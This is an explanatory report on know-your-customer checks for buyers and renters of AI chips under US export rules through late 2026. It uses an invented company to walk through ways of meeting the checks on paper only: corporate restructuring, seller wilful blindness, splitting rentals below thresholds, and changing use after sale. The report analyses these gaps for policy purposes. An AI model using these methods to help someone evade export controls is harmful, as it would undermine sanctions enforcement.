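# Know-your-customer requirements for buyers of AI compute, and how they can be met on paper only

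## Who buys AI compute and what a know-your-customer check asks

A know-your-customer (KYC) check is how a seller establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the product for, both before and during the business relationship. Banks use these checks to keep out money launderers and financiers of terrorism. Since 2023, researchers and governments have been extending them to AI compute, the computing power companies need to train and run AI models. They hope the checks will help sellers keep large amounts of compute away from certain buyers, chiefly companies in China, and from certain uses. However, a buyer may be able to pass the check on paper while the people the rule was meant to stop still use the chips.

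### From chip designer to model developer

AI compute comes from specialised chips, which pass through many companies before anyone trains a model on them. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, a fabricator makes it, and a packaging company assembles and tests it. Server makers build the chips into machines, which they sell directly or through distributors. A data center operator supplies the building, power and cooling, and a cloud provider rents out the machines by the hour. The final customer trains a model or runs one for its own users.

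One company often plays several of these roles. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that some leading AI firms run their own data centers or have exclusive partnerships with the largest cloud companies. Most developers rent because the hardware costs so much up front, so there are few big buyers. In August 2026, NVIDIA reported $89.0 billion of data center revenue for a single quarter and named CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure and Nebius among the partners already running its newest systems. Two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of NVIDIA's fiscal 2026 revenue, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026).

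However, a direct customer may not be the one using the chips. NVIDIA's *Segment Information*, a note to the same year's accounts, lists distributors, server makers and system integrators among the company's direct customers, along with cloud providers and AI model makers. NVIDIA estimates that 76% of data center purchases by buyers headquartered in Taiwan went to end customers in the United States and Europe, but the estimate does not identify those customers.

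Any company in the supply chain that can refuse a customer can also check that customer. A fabricator can decline to ship chips for a designer it has not cleared. Designers, server makers and distributors can question whoever places an order, but they deal with that buyer only at the sale. Data center operators and cloud providers deal with their renters month after month, and cloud providers also know how much each one uses. Customers are harder to identify when they buy cloud capacity through foreign resellers, who generally do not track who their customers are, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Seeks Comment On Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024). The US export rule of November 2026 applies at several links in the chain. It restricts chip designers, fabricators and packagers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), and it leads exporters to keep records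 of the checks that a foreign data center runs on its own customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### What a bank has to ask

The international know-your-customer standard for banks comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989. *Recommendation 10*, in the version published by FATF's Caribbean sister body (CFATF), first bans anonymous accounts and accounts in obviously fictitious names, then sets out a procedure in a fixed order.

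First the bank identifies the customer and verifies their identity using reliable, independent documents or data. If somebody acts on the customer's behalf, the bank also has to check that person and their authority to act.

Next the bank looks for the beneficial owner. Guidelines on the Bank for International Settlements website give FATF's definition, which is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, even if the register lists someone else. Since companies can own other companies, the bank has to trace the whole structure of ownership and control back to people. US rules from 2022 count anyone who holds at least 25% of a company or has "substantial control" over it. If a company has five equal owners, each holds only 20%, so identifying a beneficial owner depends on the vaguer test of substantial control.

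The bank then has to understand the purpose of the business relationship. It must verify identity from independent sources, but it need only obtain information on purpose "as appropriate".

The bank monitors the customer for as long as the relationship lasts. It compares the customer's transactions with what it knows about the customer and, where necessary, asks where the money comes from. It should ask more questions when the risk is higher, such as when there are nominee shareholders, an ownership structure too complex for the business, or payment from an unrelated third party. If the bank accepted a vague statement of purpose at the start, it will have little to compare the transactions with.

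In the last step, a bank that suspects money laundering reports it to the country's financial intelligence unit and may not tell the customer. If the bank cannot complete the earlier steps, it has to turn the customer away or end the business relationship, and consider filing a report.

### The 2023 proposal for compute

Microsoft's Brad Smith called for know-your-customer techniques in AI in 2023. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) turned his suggestion into the first detailed design. The paper describes what Egan and Heim wanted the US government to do then, not the rules of late 2026. In 2023, US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but no rule required American cloud providers to verify who was renting them.

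The scheme would have covered compute providers with enough chips to carry out the largest training runs, in which developers fit a model's parameters to data. In practice that meant the big cloud companies, although Egan and Heim left room to include hardware sellers and firms that use their own chips in-house. The scheme would have applied only to customers above a threshold measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and the size of a training run is the total number of these operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level of GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had then reached, and revising the threshold regularly.

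Two months later, Heim and Egan (2023) submitted a comment, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. They backed the threshold of 10^26 operations that a US executive order had just introduced. They estimated that a training run of that size would occupy 48,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days and cost at least $350 million. They also used this estimate to answer the objection about the cost of compliance. Financial firms in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on compliance in 2022, but they have to check every customer, while compute providers would have to check only the very few who spend $350 million or more on a training run.

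A provider would count each customer's chip-hours, which it records for billing anyway, and take notice at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without having passed the check would lose access. The check itself follows the bank's closely:

- proof of incorporation, the registered office, and the names of directors and senior managers
- each beneficial owner's name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number
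- a general account of what the compute is for, and details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it
- a watch for use that departs from the stated purpose, such as training where the customer had spoken of running a finished model

Providers would have kept records on all customers above the threshold but reported only those who fitted a "high-risk" profile: customers who were on US sanctions or export lists, had owners or board members with strong ties to a country of concern, had funding from an unclear source, or requested far more compute than the leading models of the day required.

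Egan and Heim thought rented access was easier to control than sold chips because a chip seller can vet the buyer only once, before the sale. After export, nobody can recall the chip or control what it computes, and a buyer can combine small purchases, each harmless alone, into a large cluster. A cloud provider can measure how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time. Egan and Heim therefore advised against a general ban on renting to Chinese customers, which they thought would cost American companies business and push China towards its own suppliers. They would have required a license only for renting above-threshold compute to companies on the Entity List, a US government list of foreign parties under special export restrictions.

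The argument seems right, but it assumes that the customer check works. Heim and Egan rate control over the end user as "limited" for sold chips and "possible" for rented ones, and the second rating holds only if the check has identified the user correctly. Otherwise, the provider can cut off any customer at any time but may not know which one to cut off.

They recognized many of the difficulties themselves. Shell companies could hide the real owner. A developer could split a project into pieces below the threshold and spread them over several providers, just as bank customers split up their cash deposits once banks had to report anything above $10,000. Providers could catch this by sharing information, but antitrust law may prevent them. Declared purposes are especially hard to check, because providers promise their customers privacy, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it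 technically impossible for them to see what a customer is running. They would have to rely on outward signs. In training, thousands of chips exchange data with one another and send little outside, whereas a model in service sends a steady stream of answers to many addresses. A provider can use such signs to detect that somebody is training a large model, but not to identify who the model is for.

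### Three purposes

Governments use these checks for different purposes, and each purpose requires different facts. One purpose is to deny compute to rival states, which requires knowing who the customer is and who owns or controls it. By the mid-2020s, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Lawyers call this remote access, which means using chips in another company's data center, typically by renting capacity (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

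Another aim is to prevent harmful use, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Nationality is a poor guide to this risk, because a customer with valid documents and no foreign owner can still train a dangerous model. Egan and Heim also conceded that a high compute threshold would miss small specialised models, some of which already raised concerns about biochemical weapons.

The remaining purpose is to show governments who is developing what, which does not require a provider to refuse anybody. Heim and colleagues describe cloud providers as record keepers whose files could show where AI development is heading, link computing jobs to real companies, and help investigators after an accident. A proposal can also combine purposes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that customers document their intended projects and that only verified and approved users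 get enough compute to train the most advanced models.

A false name damages the three to different degrees. It completely defeats a policy of denial. It makes the government's record of who is doing what unreliable, although the amount of compute is still visible. It may matter less for preventing harmful use, provided that somebody is monitoring what the machines do.

A government can also base a requirement on who the buyer or user is, for instance where its parent company has its headquarters, or on declared use, meaning what the buyer says it will do with the compute. Or it can attach the requirement to a training run, usually one above a certain size, whoever carries it out.

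### Four ways to comply on paper

Nominal compliance means meeting the wording of a condition without fulfilling its purpose. It is often a relabelled sale, in which the buyer, owner or stated purpose changes but the same user still gets the compute.

Ellery Compute, an invented company, orders servers with 1,000 H100 chips from a distributor and installs them in a country friendly to the United States, intending them for a model developer in Shenzhen. Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide a company headquartered in China with more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals about 750 H100 chips, according to the conversion reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so Ellery's order exceeds it. The order would have fallen outside the 2023 scheme, because on Heim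 and Egan's figures 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations.

Ellery can falsely tell the distributor that its customers are a local bank and a university, and sign the form. This is the crudest method and the one a KYC check catches best, because a distributor who calls the university will find out.

The developer can also restructure itself so that a truthful answer passes the check. Its owners set up a holding company in the friendly country, register the head office there and move the contracts across. Ellery then correctly states that neither its customer nor the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, although the same engineers in Shenzhen still train the same model. More diligent verification does not help, because every document is genuine. If the staff, the management and the control of the model had really moved, many people would say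 that the developer had satisfied the rule's purpose. How much has to move before that is true depends on what that purpose was.

Sometimes the weak point is the seller. Suppose Ellery is four months old, has no website and pays from an unrelated firm's account. A bank would treat the payment alone as a warning sign. The distributor files the signed form and asks nothing further, because an honest answer could end the sale. The distributor has not lied, and Ellery may well not have either, because nobody asked. Heim and Egan were describing this kind of conduct when they wrote about companies that keep to the black letter of the law. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the current US rule tries to stop suppliers from claiming ignorance by presuming that they know of a prohibited use if the data center withholds information about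 its customers.

Finally, the use can change after the sale. Ellery does rent its machines to the bank and the university for the first six months. When those contracts run out, it offers the capacity to the developer in Shenzhen, which pays more. Ellery's answers were true when it gave them, so even a perfect check at the time would have found nothing wrong. The National Law Review reports that a change of this kind now needs fresh authorization from BIS. But the distributor cannot switch the chips off, and unless it keeps asking, it will probably learn of the new customer only if Ellery mentions it.

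## What the rules require of sellers, data centers and renters

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers, much as banks do. Providers would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and the IP addresses used to access the account. If the customer was a company, the provider would have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone with a 25% share or substantial control. Foreign resellers of American cloud capacity would have had to do the same, and every provider would have certified its procedures to Commerce once a year.

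Providers would also have had to tell Commerce within 15 days if they knew a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have had to identify the customer and include what the provider knew about the training run. Filing it would not by itself have required the provider to drop the customer.

These duties covered only foreign customers, so a foreign developer could most easily have avoided them by renting through an American company. A provider would have missed the developer if it checked only the company's name instead of properly tracing its ownership.

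Commerce had not adopted the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that was the basis for reporting training runs. An older order, from January 2021, still authorized the identity checks, but no final rule appears to have followed. The November 2026 rule does not replace the proposal, because it amends the export regulations and concerns data centers abroad.

### A condition for selling chips to China

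In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would deny applications to sell certain less powerful AI chips to China and began reviewing them case by case. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions, which include a know-your-customer (KYC) check.

Most of the conditions protect American customers. Under the Federal Register text, a product's shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its shipments to US customers, and the order may not take foundry capacity away from American buyers. The KYC condition is that the company receiving the chips will have "rigorous" procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely, including anyone barred under part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts particular users and uses.

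BIS is licensing a sale to one Chinese buyer while trying to keep others, such as military suppliers, from getting access to the chips, and it leaves the screening to the buyer. As worded, the condition doesn't specify which documents the buyer must collect or what share of ownership matters. It is also a promise about what the buyer will do once it has the chips.

According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must also give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located, or whose ultimate parent is located, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The summary also says that a US laboratory with no stake in the sale tests how powerful the chips are. But BIS learns who will use them from the companies that want the sale to go through.

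### The remote access rule of November 2026

The main rule now in force is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It targets the renting of chips abroad by restricted companies, meaning those that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Katten lists 24 embargoed countries, of which China is plainly the most important.

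A new section of the export regulations, § 744.24, covers shipments of advanced chips, or servers containing them, to data centers outside the United States. The supplier needs a license if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Under US export rules, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable.

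Law firms describe the covered companies differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies merely located in China, or owned or controlled by people there. BIS's wording is narrower and depends on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Under that wording, an American bank's Shanghai office is not a restricted company.

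BIS reviews applications under § 744.24 case by case. Katten notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to sell the newest chips to Chinese companies. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting permission to rent those chips in another country than to own them.

### The threshold in chips

TPP stands for total processing performance, the export rules' measure of one chip's computing power. It is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips, so the threshold in H200s is:

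12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data center can give restricted companies up to 757 H200s without crossing the threshold. The limit is lower for newer chips, and National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s are enough to cross it. Nvidia also sells the B300 in racks of 72, and four racks exceed the threshold.

TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done. Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme would have added up a customer's chip-hours, so a small cluster used for long enough would have reached the limit. Under the new rule, a restricted company can run 757 H200s for years and stay below the threshold, but would exceed it by running 800 for a weekend. The new threshold is easier to apply because an operator only has to know how many chips it has made available. It is low compared with the 48,000 chips that Egan and Heim had in mind for one very large training run.

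The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Biden administration issued, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), to regulate the worldwide spread of the most advanced models and large clusters of chips. The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers, required licenses for chips worldwide and controlled the export of some models' weights, the numbers that a training run produces. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did. The Diffusion Rule would have let a supplier ship up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to any one customer without a license. The new threshold is not directly comparable because it concerns only what restricted companies can use, though WilmerHale calls it "notably low" next to the old figure.

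### One restricted customer or all of them together

It is unclear whether a data center should count each restricted customer's access to compute against the threshold separately or add all the customers' access together. BIS uses the singular in one passage, referring to access "to or for an entity", and the plural in others. WilmerHale describes counting the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive, which suggests a combined total. Katten describes compute provided to "a" company and advises operators to track it by customer group, which suggests separate counts.

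The difference is large for a data center with ten unrelated restricted customers. The table assumes the data center is big enough that none of them uses more than half of it.

| H200s rented by the ten customers | Aggregate TPP | If BIS counts them together | If BIS counts each separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 each | 7,916,000 | No license | No license |
| 100 each | 15,832,000 | License | No license |
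| 757 each | 119,848,240 | License | No license |
| 800 for one, 10 for each of the others | 14,090,480 | License | License |

If each company's chips are counted separately, the data center could provide ten Chinese companies with almost ten times the threshold in total without anybody needing a license. Counting the chips together would limit it to 757 for all ten companies, or about 75 each.

Counting restricted customers together seems the better reading, because the threshold describes what a data center provides and BIS wants to keep restricted companies from getting enough computing power to train or run advanced models. But a plural in a legal text often also covers the singular, so the grammar is weak evidence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the threshold and how it is added up among the points companies should comment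 on. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator has to count all its restricted customers together.

The choice also affects how much a buyer has to hide. If BIS counts each company's chips separately, a developer that wants 3,000 chips can rent 750 through each of four Chinese companies with no common parent, none of which has to hide that it is Chinese. If BIS counts them jointly, the developer has to rent most of the chips through companies that look non-Chinese, or from other data centers.

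The rule makes the second option harder by counting "linked data centers" together, meaning separate sites that share resources and workloads as one, even if the link is only digital. But two unconnected data centers with different owners count separately, so a developer could rent 700 chips in each. It could not easily use them for one large training run, but it could run separate experiments or serve finished models to users. If the developer later connected the two clusters itself, each operator would still see only its own 700 chips.

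### What the seller has to find out

Note 3 to § 744.24 explains how a supplier can show that it did not know of a prohibited use. The supplier must obtain information about the foreign data center's KYC checks on its customers and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks should cover whether anyone located or headquartered in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the customers. If the data center cannot or will not answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

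The supplier may also have to find out who its customer's customers serve. Holland & Knight explains that BIS considers compute to be provided "for" a restricted company even when an unrestricted customer rents it, if that customer trains a model for the restricted company, helps train one, or provides the company with models. If a Japanese firm rents 2,000 chips in Norway and sells the finished model to a bank in Beijing, the company that sold the chips to the Norwegian data center might have needed a license, even though it has never dealt with the Japanese firm or the bank.

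Existing contracts may not give suppliers and operators the right to such information, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Katten advises operators to have customers declare what they will use the compute for, to ban resale to restricted companies, and to reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off. The declaration has limited value without the audit, because the customer can sign it and the operator can file it and pass it to the supplier without anyone checking that it is true.

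Note 3 is also broader than the license requirement, which depends on where a company is headquartered. Under the note, the data center has to look for any ownership or control from a restricted country. As the law firms quote it, the note sets no minimum share, unlike the 50 percent ownership rules elsewhere in US sanctions law. Read literally, it would require the data center to report a large listed company because a few people in Shanghai hold its shares.

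The wider question helps with a customer like Ellery Compute's invented one, the Shenzhen developer that restructured itself to pass a headquarters check. A data center that follows Note 3 also has to find out who owns the new holding company, and the owners live in Shenzhen. BIS added this question to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs", National Law Review reports.

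What the supplier should do with the answer is less clear. On paper, neither the developer nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Holland & Knight thinks the note may define "ultimate parent" to include whoever controls the company, in which case the supplier needs a license. Otherwise, the supplier could ship the chips without a license even after asking the right question and getting an honest answer.

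### Changes of use, old contracts and recommender systems

The license requirement continues after the sale. If a data center later starts giving restricted companies more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, whoever holds or operates the hardware needs a license, even if somebody else imported it. Jones Day explains that a supplier that ships without a license must tell the recipient about this duty. A company that buys the servers second-hand has the same duty, whether or not anyone passed the notice on. The rule therefore depends on operators being honest when their customers change. An operator who wants to hide the change can simply not apply, and BIS would have to discover it some other way.

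Data centers that already served restricted companies above the threshold when the rule appeared have 90 days to get a license. Counted from 19 November 2026, that period ends on 17 February 2027. Those that continue without a license after that "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule does not specify which existing arrangements qualify. WilmerHale points to a more basic problem: BIS does not identify the prohibition that such a license would lift. The chips are already in the building and the customer has not changed, so it is hard to say what the operator would be exporting.

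The rules make one exception based on what the compute is for. A supplier needs no license if restricted companies use the compute only for a "commercial recommender system", a tool that ranks or suggests products or content, such as the videos in a social media feed. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this, and it may not generate text, images, software or other new content. BIS believes recommenders do not pose the same threat to national security. To use the exception, the supplier must report the customer, the amount of compute and the checks it made.

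A company that uses the exception for thousands of chips can name a real recommender system, because many large internet companies have one. However, the supplier cannot see whether the chips are used "exclusively" for that purpose, and the same chips can train a language model at night. The data center operator is better placed to detect this, but only if it monitors what its customer runs. A false declaration would also be more attractive here than elsewhere in the rule, because it removes the need for a license, whatever the number of chips.

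The exception is also badly drafted. Katten points out that it conflicts with the preamble, BIS's explanation at the front of the rule. Under the preamble, data centers that run recommenders have only 90 days before they too must have a license. Katten recommends that companies confirm the exception is available before relying on it.

### The older rule as BIS now interprets it

An older rule may apply even below the threshold. Since October 2023, § 744.23 has required a license for advanced chips that are "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or an embargoed country. Many companies took this to mean chips that such an entity would receive. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS states that the phrase has always also covered chips that such an entity buys, directly or indirectly, and has installed elsewhere, as well as chips in a data center where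 it is the main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the total compute.

This test has no minimum size. Suppose a small data center with 700 H200s rents 400 of them to a developer in Shenzhen. The rented chips are well below 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, but the developer uses 57% of the data center's compute, so BIS would say the supplier needed a license under § 744.23. A data center with 10,000 H200s could rent the same developer 757 of them without meeting either test.

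Here the wording clearly refers to a single user. If two unrelated Chinese developers each rent 45% of a small data center, neither is its main user, although together they rent nearly all of it. A developer could also fall below the threshold by bringing in a second tenant, or by having the operator install more machines for other customers. Either step would really reduce the developer's share of the data center, but the developer would have as many chips as before.

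BIS also applies this interpretation to past conduct. It tells companies that have violated § 744.23 under this interpretation to disclose the violation themselves. Katten recommends that they talk to a lawyer first.

### Licenses for particular countries

Under the rule, a supplier needs a license to send any number of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security believes chips are more likely to reach prohibited users from these countries than from most others. It will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates. It also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with consequences ranging from new license requirements to import restrictions.

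The country requirement does not apply if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. In exchange, the supplier must report each sale to BIS at the start of the following month. The report lists the parties, their ultimate parents, any further end users, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity (National Law Review gives the full list). These reports give BIS more regular information than it gets about most sales. But the exemption also gives buyers in Malaysia a new reason to have an American parent company, and it relies on the kind of headquarters test that a Chinese company can try to pass by restructuring. WilmerHale notes that § 744.24, by contrast, has no exception for data centers run by US companies, so an American operator in Malaysia still needs a license to serve restricted companies above the threshold.

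Lawyers disagree about how the rule treats the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight describes a new license requirement for the UAE with an exception for certain preapproved entities. BIS's own summary lists only the five countries and does not mention such an exception. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) also lists only the five. The UAE requirement is probably an old one. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) named the UAE among the countries for which BIS began to require a license in October 2023. The Diffusion Rule replaced those requirements with a worldwide one, and Morrison Foerster describes the November 2026 rule as restoring them. A supplier therefore needs a license for the UAE even though it is not one of the five countries.

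Chip factories also have to check where their design customers are headquartered. National Law Review advises them to screen these customers again by both their own location and their ultimate parent's. If either is in one of the restricted or newly controlled countries, the designer will generally need BIS's approval or authorization before a factory can treat its advanced chips as uncontrolled. Without this rule, a Chinese company that could neither buy nor rent American chips might design its own and have them made abroad.

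### What the rule does not cover

The largest gap is in the United States itself. Section 744.24 applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, and National Law Review concludes that it does not cover compute rented from American data centers. A Chinese developer could rent 5,000 chips in Virginia, and this rule would not require anybody to get a license or even to establish who the developer was. The 2024 proposal would have required that identity check. Controlling chips in Norway more tightly than chips in Virginia makes some sense because a US authority can inspect a data center in Virginia and order it to stop, but it can do so only if it knows there is something to look for.

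Below the threshold, a restricted company can rent chips openly if it stays within the 50 percent test and outside the five countries' license requirements. For example, it could rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centers. BIS may have intended this, since it describes its aim as limiting "significant" volumes of compute, and a lower threshold would catch many ordinary businesses that have a Chinese parent. However, every operator knows how many chips its restricted customers can rent without reaching the threshold.

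A bank has to verify a customer's identity from reliable, independent sources, but Note 3 requires the supplier to obtain information about the data center's checks from the data center itself. The data center has learned much of what it knows from customers who want to use its chips, and those customers may be the only people who know who will get the finished model. This could work well if everyone in the chain is careful, since the data center deals with its renters every month and the supplier never meets them. But if the data center's checks are poor, reporting them to the supplier doesn't improve them. The requirement does give BIS a record of who provided the information, which may help to punish a false answer later.

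The supplier must be able to provide "sufficient" information to verify compliance, but the law firms' accounts don't list which documents would be sufficient. The 2024 proposal listed the information required, down to the customer's internet addresses. A supplier could read the new standard as requiring a full ownership chart for every large customer, or only a letter in which the data center confirms that it checks its customers and found no problems. Most suppliers will probably want to know whether BIS accepts the letter before they pay for an ownership chart.

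### Does BIS have authority over rented compute?

BIS told companies in 2009 and again in 2014 that export controls did not apply to cloud services, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The reason, in a passage that WilmerHale quotes, was that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". When a customer rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays there and the customer receives the results of its calculations.

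BIS now gets around this problem by regulating the chip. It has long been able to require a license for an export because of what the buyer will do with the product, and a buyer can use a chip to rent computing power to a Chinese company. This argument looks fairly strong when a supplier ships new chips to a data center and knows about the Chinese customer, because there is an export and the license requirement depends on its end use.

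BIS's position is weaker when the chips arrived lawfully years ago and the operator takes on a new customer. BIS treats this as a "transfer (in-country)", although the chips do not move. The export regulations give this reading some support, because they define such a transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. But if a new cloud customer is a new end user, it is hard to see how the 2009 advice was right. When an arrangement predates the rule and has not changed, BIS cannot point even to a transfer.

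BIS's most doubtful claim is that § 744.23 has covered the main remote user of a data center since 2023. When BIS corrected those rules in April 2024, Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* noted that BIS had not discussed whether further controls might cover customers who use cloud services to develop large AI models. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier data center projects "contestable". A company that read the 2009 advice, saw no contrary rule and rented chips to a Chinese developer had good reason to think it was acting lawfully.

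BIS also weakened its own case by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expand its power to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new law. This does not prove that BIS lacks the power, since an agency can ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has, but a court would probably want an explanation. The government also seems to have been divided over the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, which is unusual for a rule that BIS has to enforce.

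The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law by 18 November 2026. If the outgoing Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Meanwhile the rule is binding, and companies can send comments until 19 January 2027, but doing so does not delay it. An operator abroad might successfully dispute BIS's authority over the chips it already has, but it would still need BIS's goodwill to buy more.

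## Why a seller may settle for paperwork: penalties, knowledge and incentives

A supplier that files a data center's letter without calling any of its customers saves time and keeps the sale. If the supplier cares only about money, a fine deters it from a doubtful sale only when:

chance of a fine × size of the fine > profit on the sale

To impose the fine, BIS has to find out where the chips went. When the rule depends on knowledge, BIS also has to show that the supplier knew, so the chance of a fine is the chance that BIS can do both.

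### When a fine is large enough

The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* sets the maximum civil fine for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the $300,000 to $374,474 by January 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*, but the maximum for a large chip order is still twice the order's value.

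Suppose a supplier sells servers for $100 million and half of that is profit. The maximum fine is $200 million, so the supplier loses on average only if the chance of a fine exceeds:

50 ÷ 200 = 25%

The chance of a fine needed to deter a seller is half the seller's profit margin, whatever the size of the order. For a distributor with a 10% margin, a 5% chance is enough. Smugglers are harder to deter because their margins are larger. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* gives a price of about $600,000 for a B300 system outside China and about $2.8 million inside it in October 2026. Deterring a reseller who bought at the first price and sold at the second would take a 39% chance of a fine.

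The chance needed is even higher in practice, because BIS does not always impose the maximum fine and fines come late. If the supplier pays $200 million five years after the sale and could have earned 10% a year on the money, the fine is equivalent to $124 million at the time of the sale. That raises the chance needed from 25% to 40%.

We can't tell whether the chance is that high, because nobody knows how many violations BIS misses. BIS completed 1,840 checks on how buyers used its controlled goods in fiscal 2025, but only 54 before shipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. It also sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative cases, which suggests many companies it catches pay nothing.

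Suppliers also risk criminal penalties and export bans, however. If a company breaks the law wilfully, a court can fine it up to $1 million, imprison the individuals responsible for up to 20 years and make it forfeit the gross proceeds, which here would be the whole $100 million. Commerce can ban a company from exporting controlled goods for up to ten years after a conviction, and it can also impose a ban as a civil penalty. If the supplier earns $1 billion a year from its other exports, a one-year ban on top of the civil fine would cost it $1.2 billion, and a 4% chance of that would be enough to deter the sale.

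A ban therefore deters an established company much more than a trading firm set up for one deal. But BIS may hesitate to ban a company that the rest of the American chip industry depends on, and if the company expects that, the threat deters it less.

Penalties in other countries can be much smaller. Taiwan plans a maximum of five years in prison and a fine of around $92,500 for smuggling AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. On a $100 million sale, that fine would be too small to deter anyone even if it were certain, so deterrence depends on the threat of prison. Singapore had no law against exporting the chips to China, and prosecutors there charged suspected smugglers with fraud and money laundering.

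David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, also called the fines "not enough" in testimony published in February (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026). A bill in the House of Representatives would raise the maximum fine to four times the value of the transaction, which would halve the chance needed in the example to 12.5% (U.S. Congress, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44 to 0 in April 2026 (wtfvote.us, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*). Peters favors an increase of at least that size, but warned Congress not to discourage companies from reporting their own violations (*US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*).

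BIS has meanwhile become much more active, with its civil and criminal penalties rising from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In February 2026 it settled with the equipment maker Applied Materials for $252 million, which Peters described as the statutory maximum (The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that too many companies had treated export controls as "a cost of doing business" (Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*). The inequality predicts this attitude when the expected fine is below the profit.

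### When it pays not to know

A supplier can lower its chance of a fine by learning less about its customer. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the buyer of $100 million of its servers is a front for a restricted company. A thorough inquiry would cost $500,000 and reveal whether the buyer is a front, and the supplier would refuse the sale if it were. Suppose also that BIS discovers 40% of sales to fronts and, if the supplier never asked, can prove that the supplier knew in only 30% of the cases it discovers.

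If the supplier sells without asking, it can expect to make (in millions of dollars):

50 − (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 200) = 42.8

If it inquires first, it loses the sale whenever the buyer is a front:

(0.7 × 50) − 0.5 = 34.5

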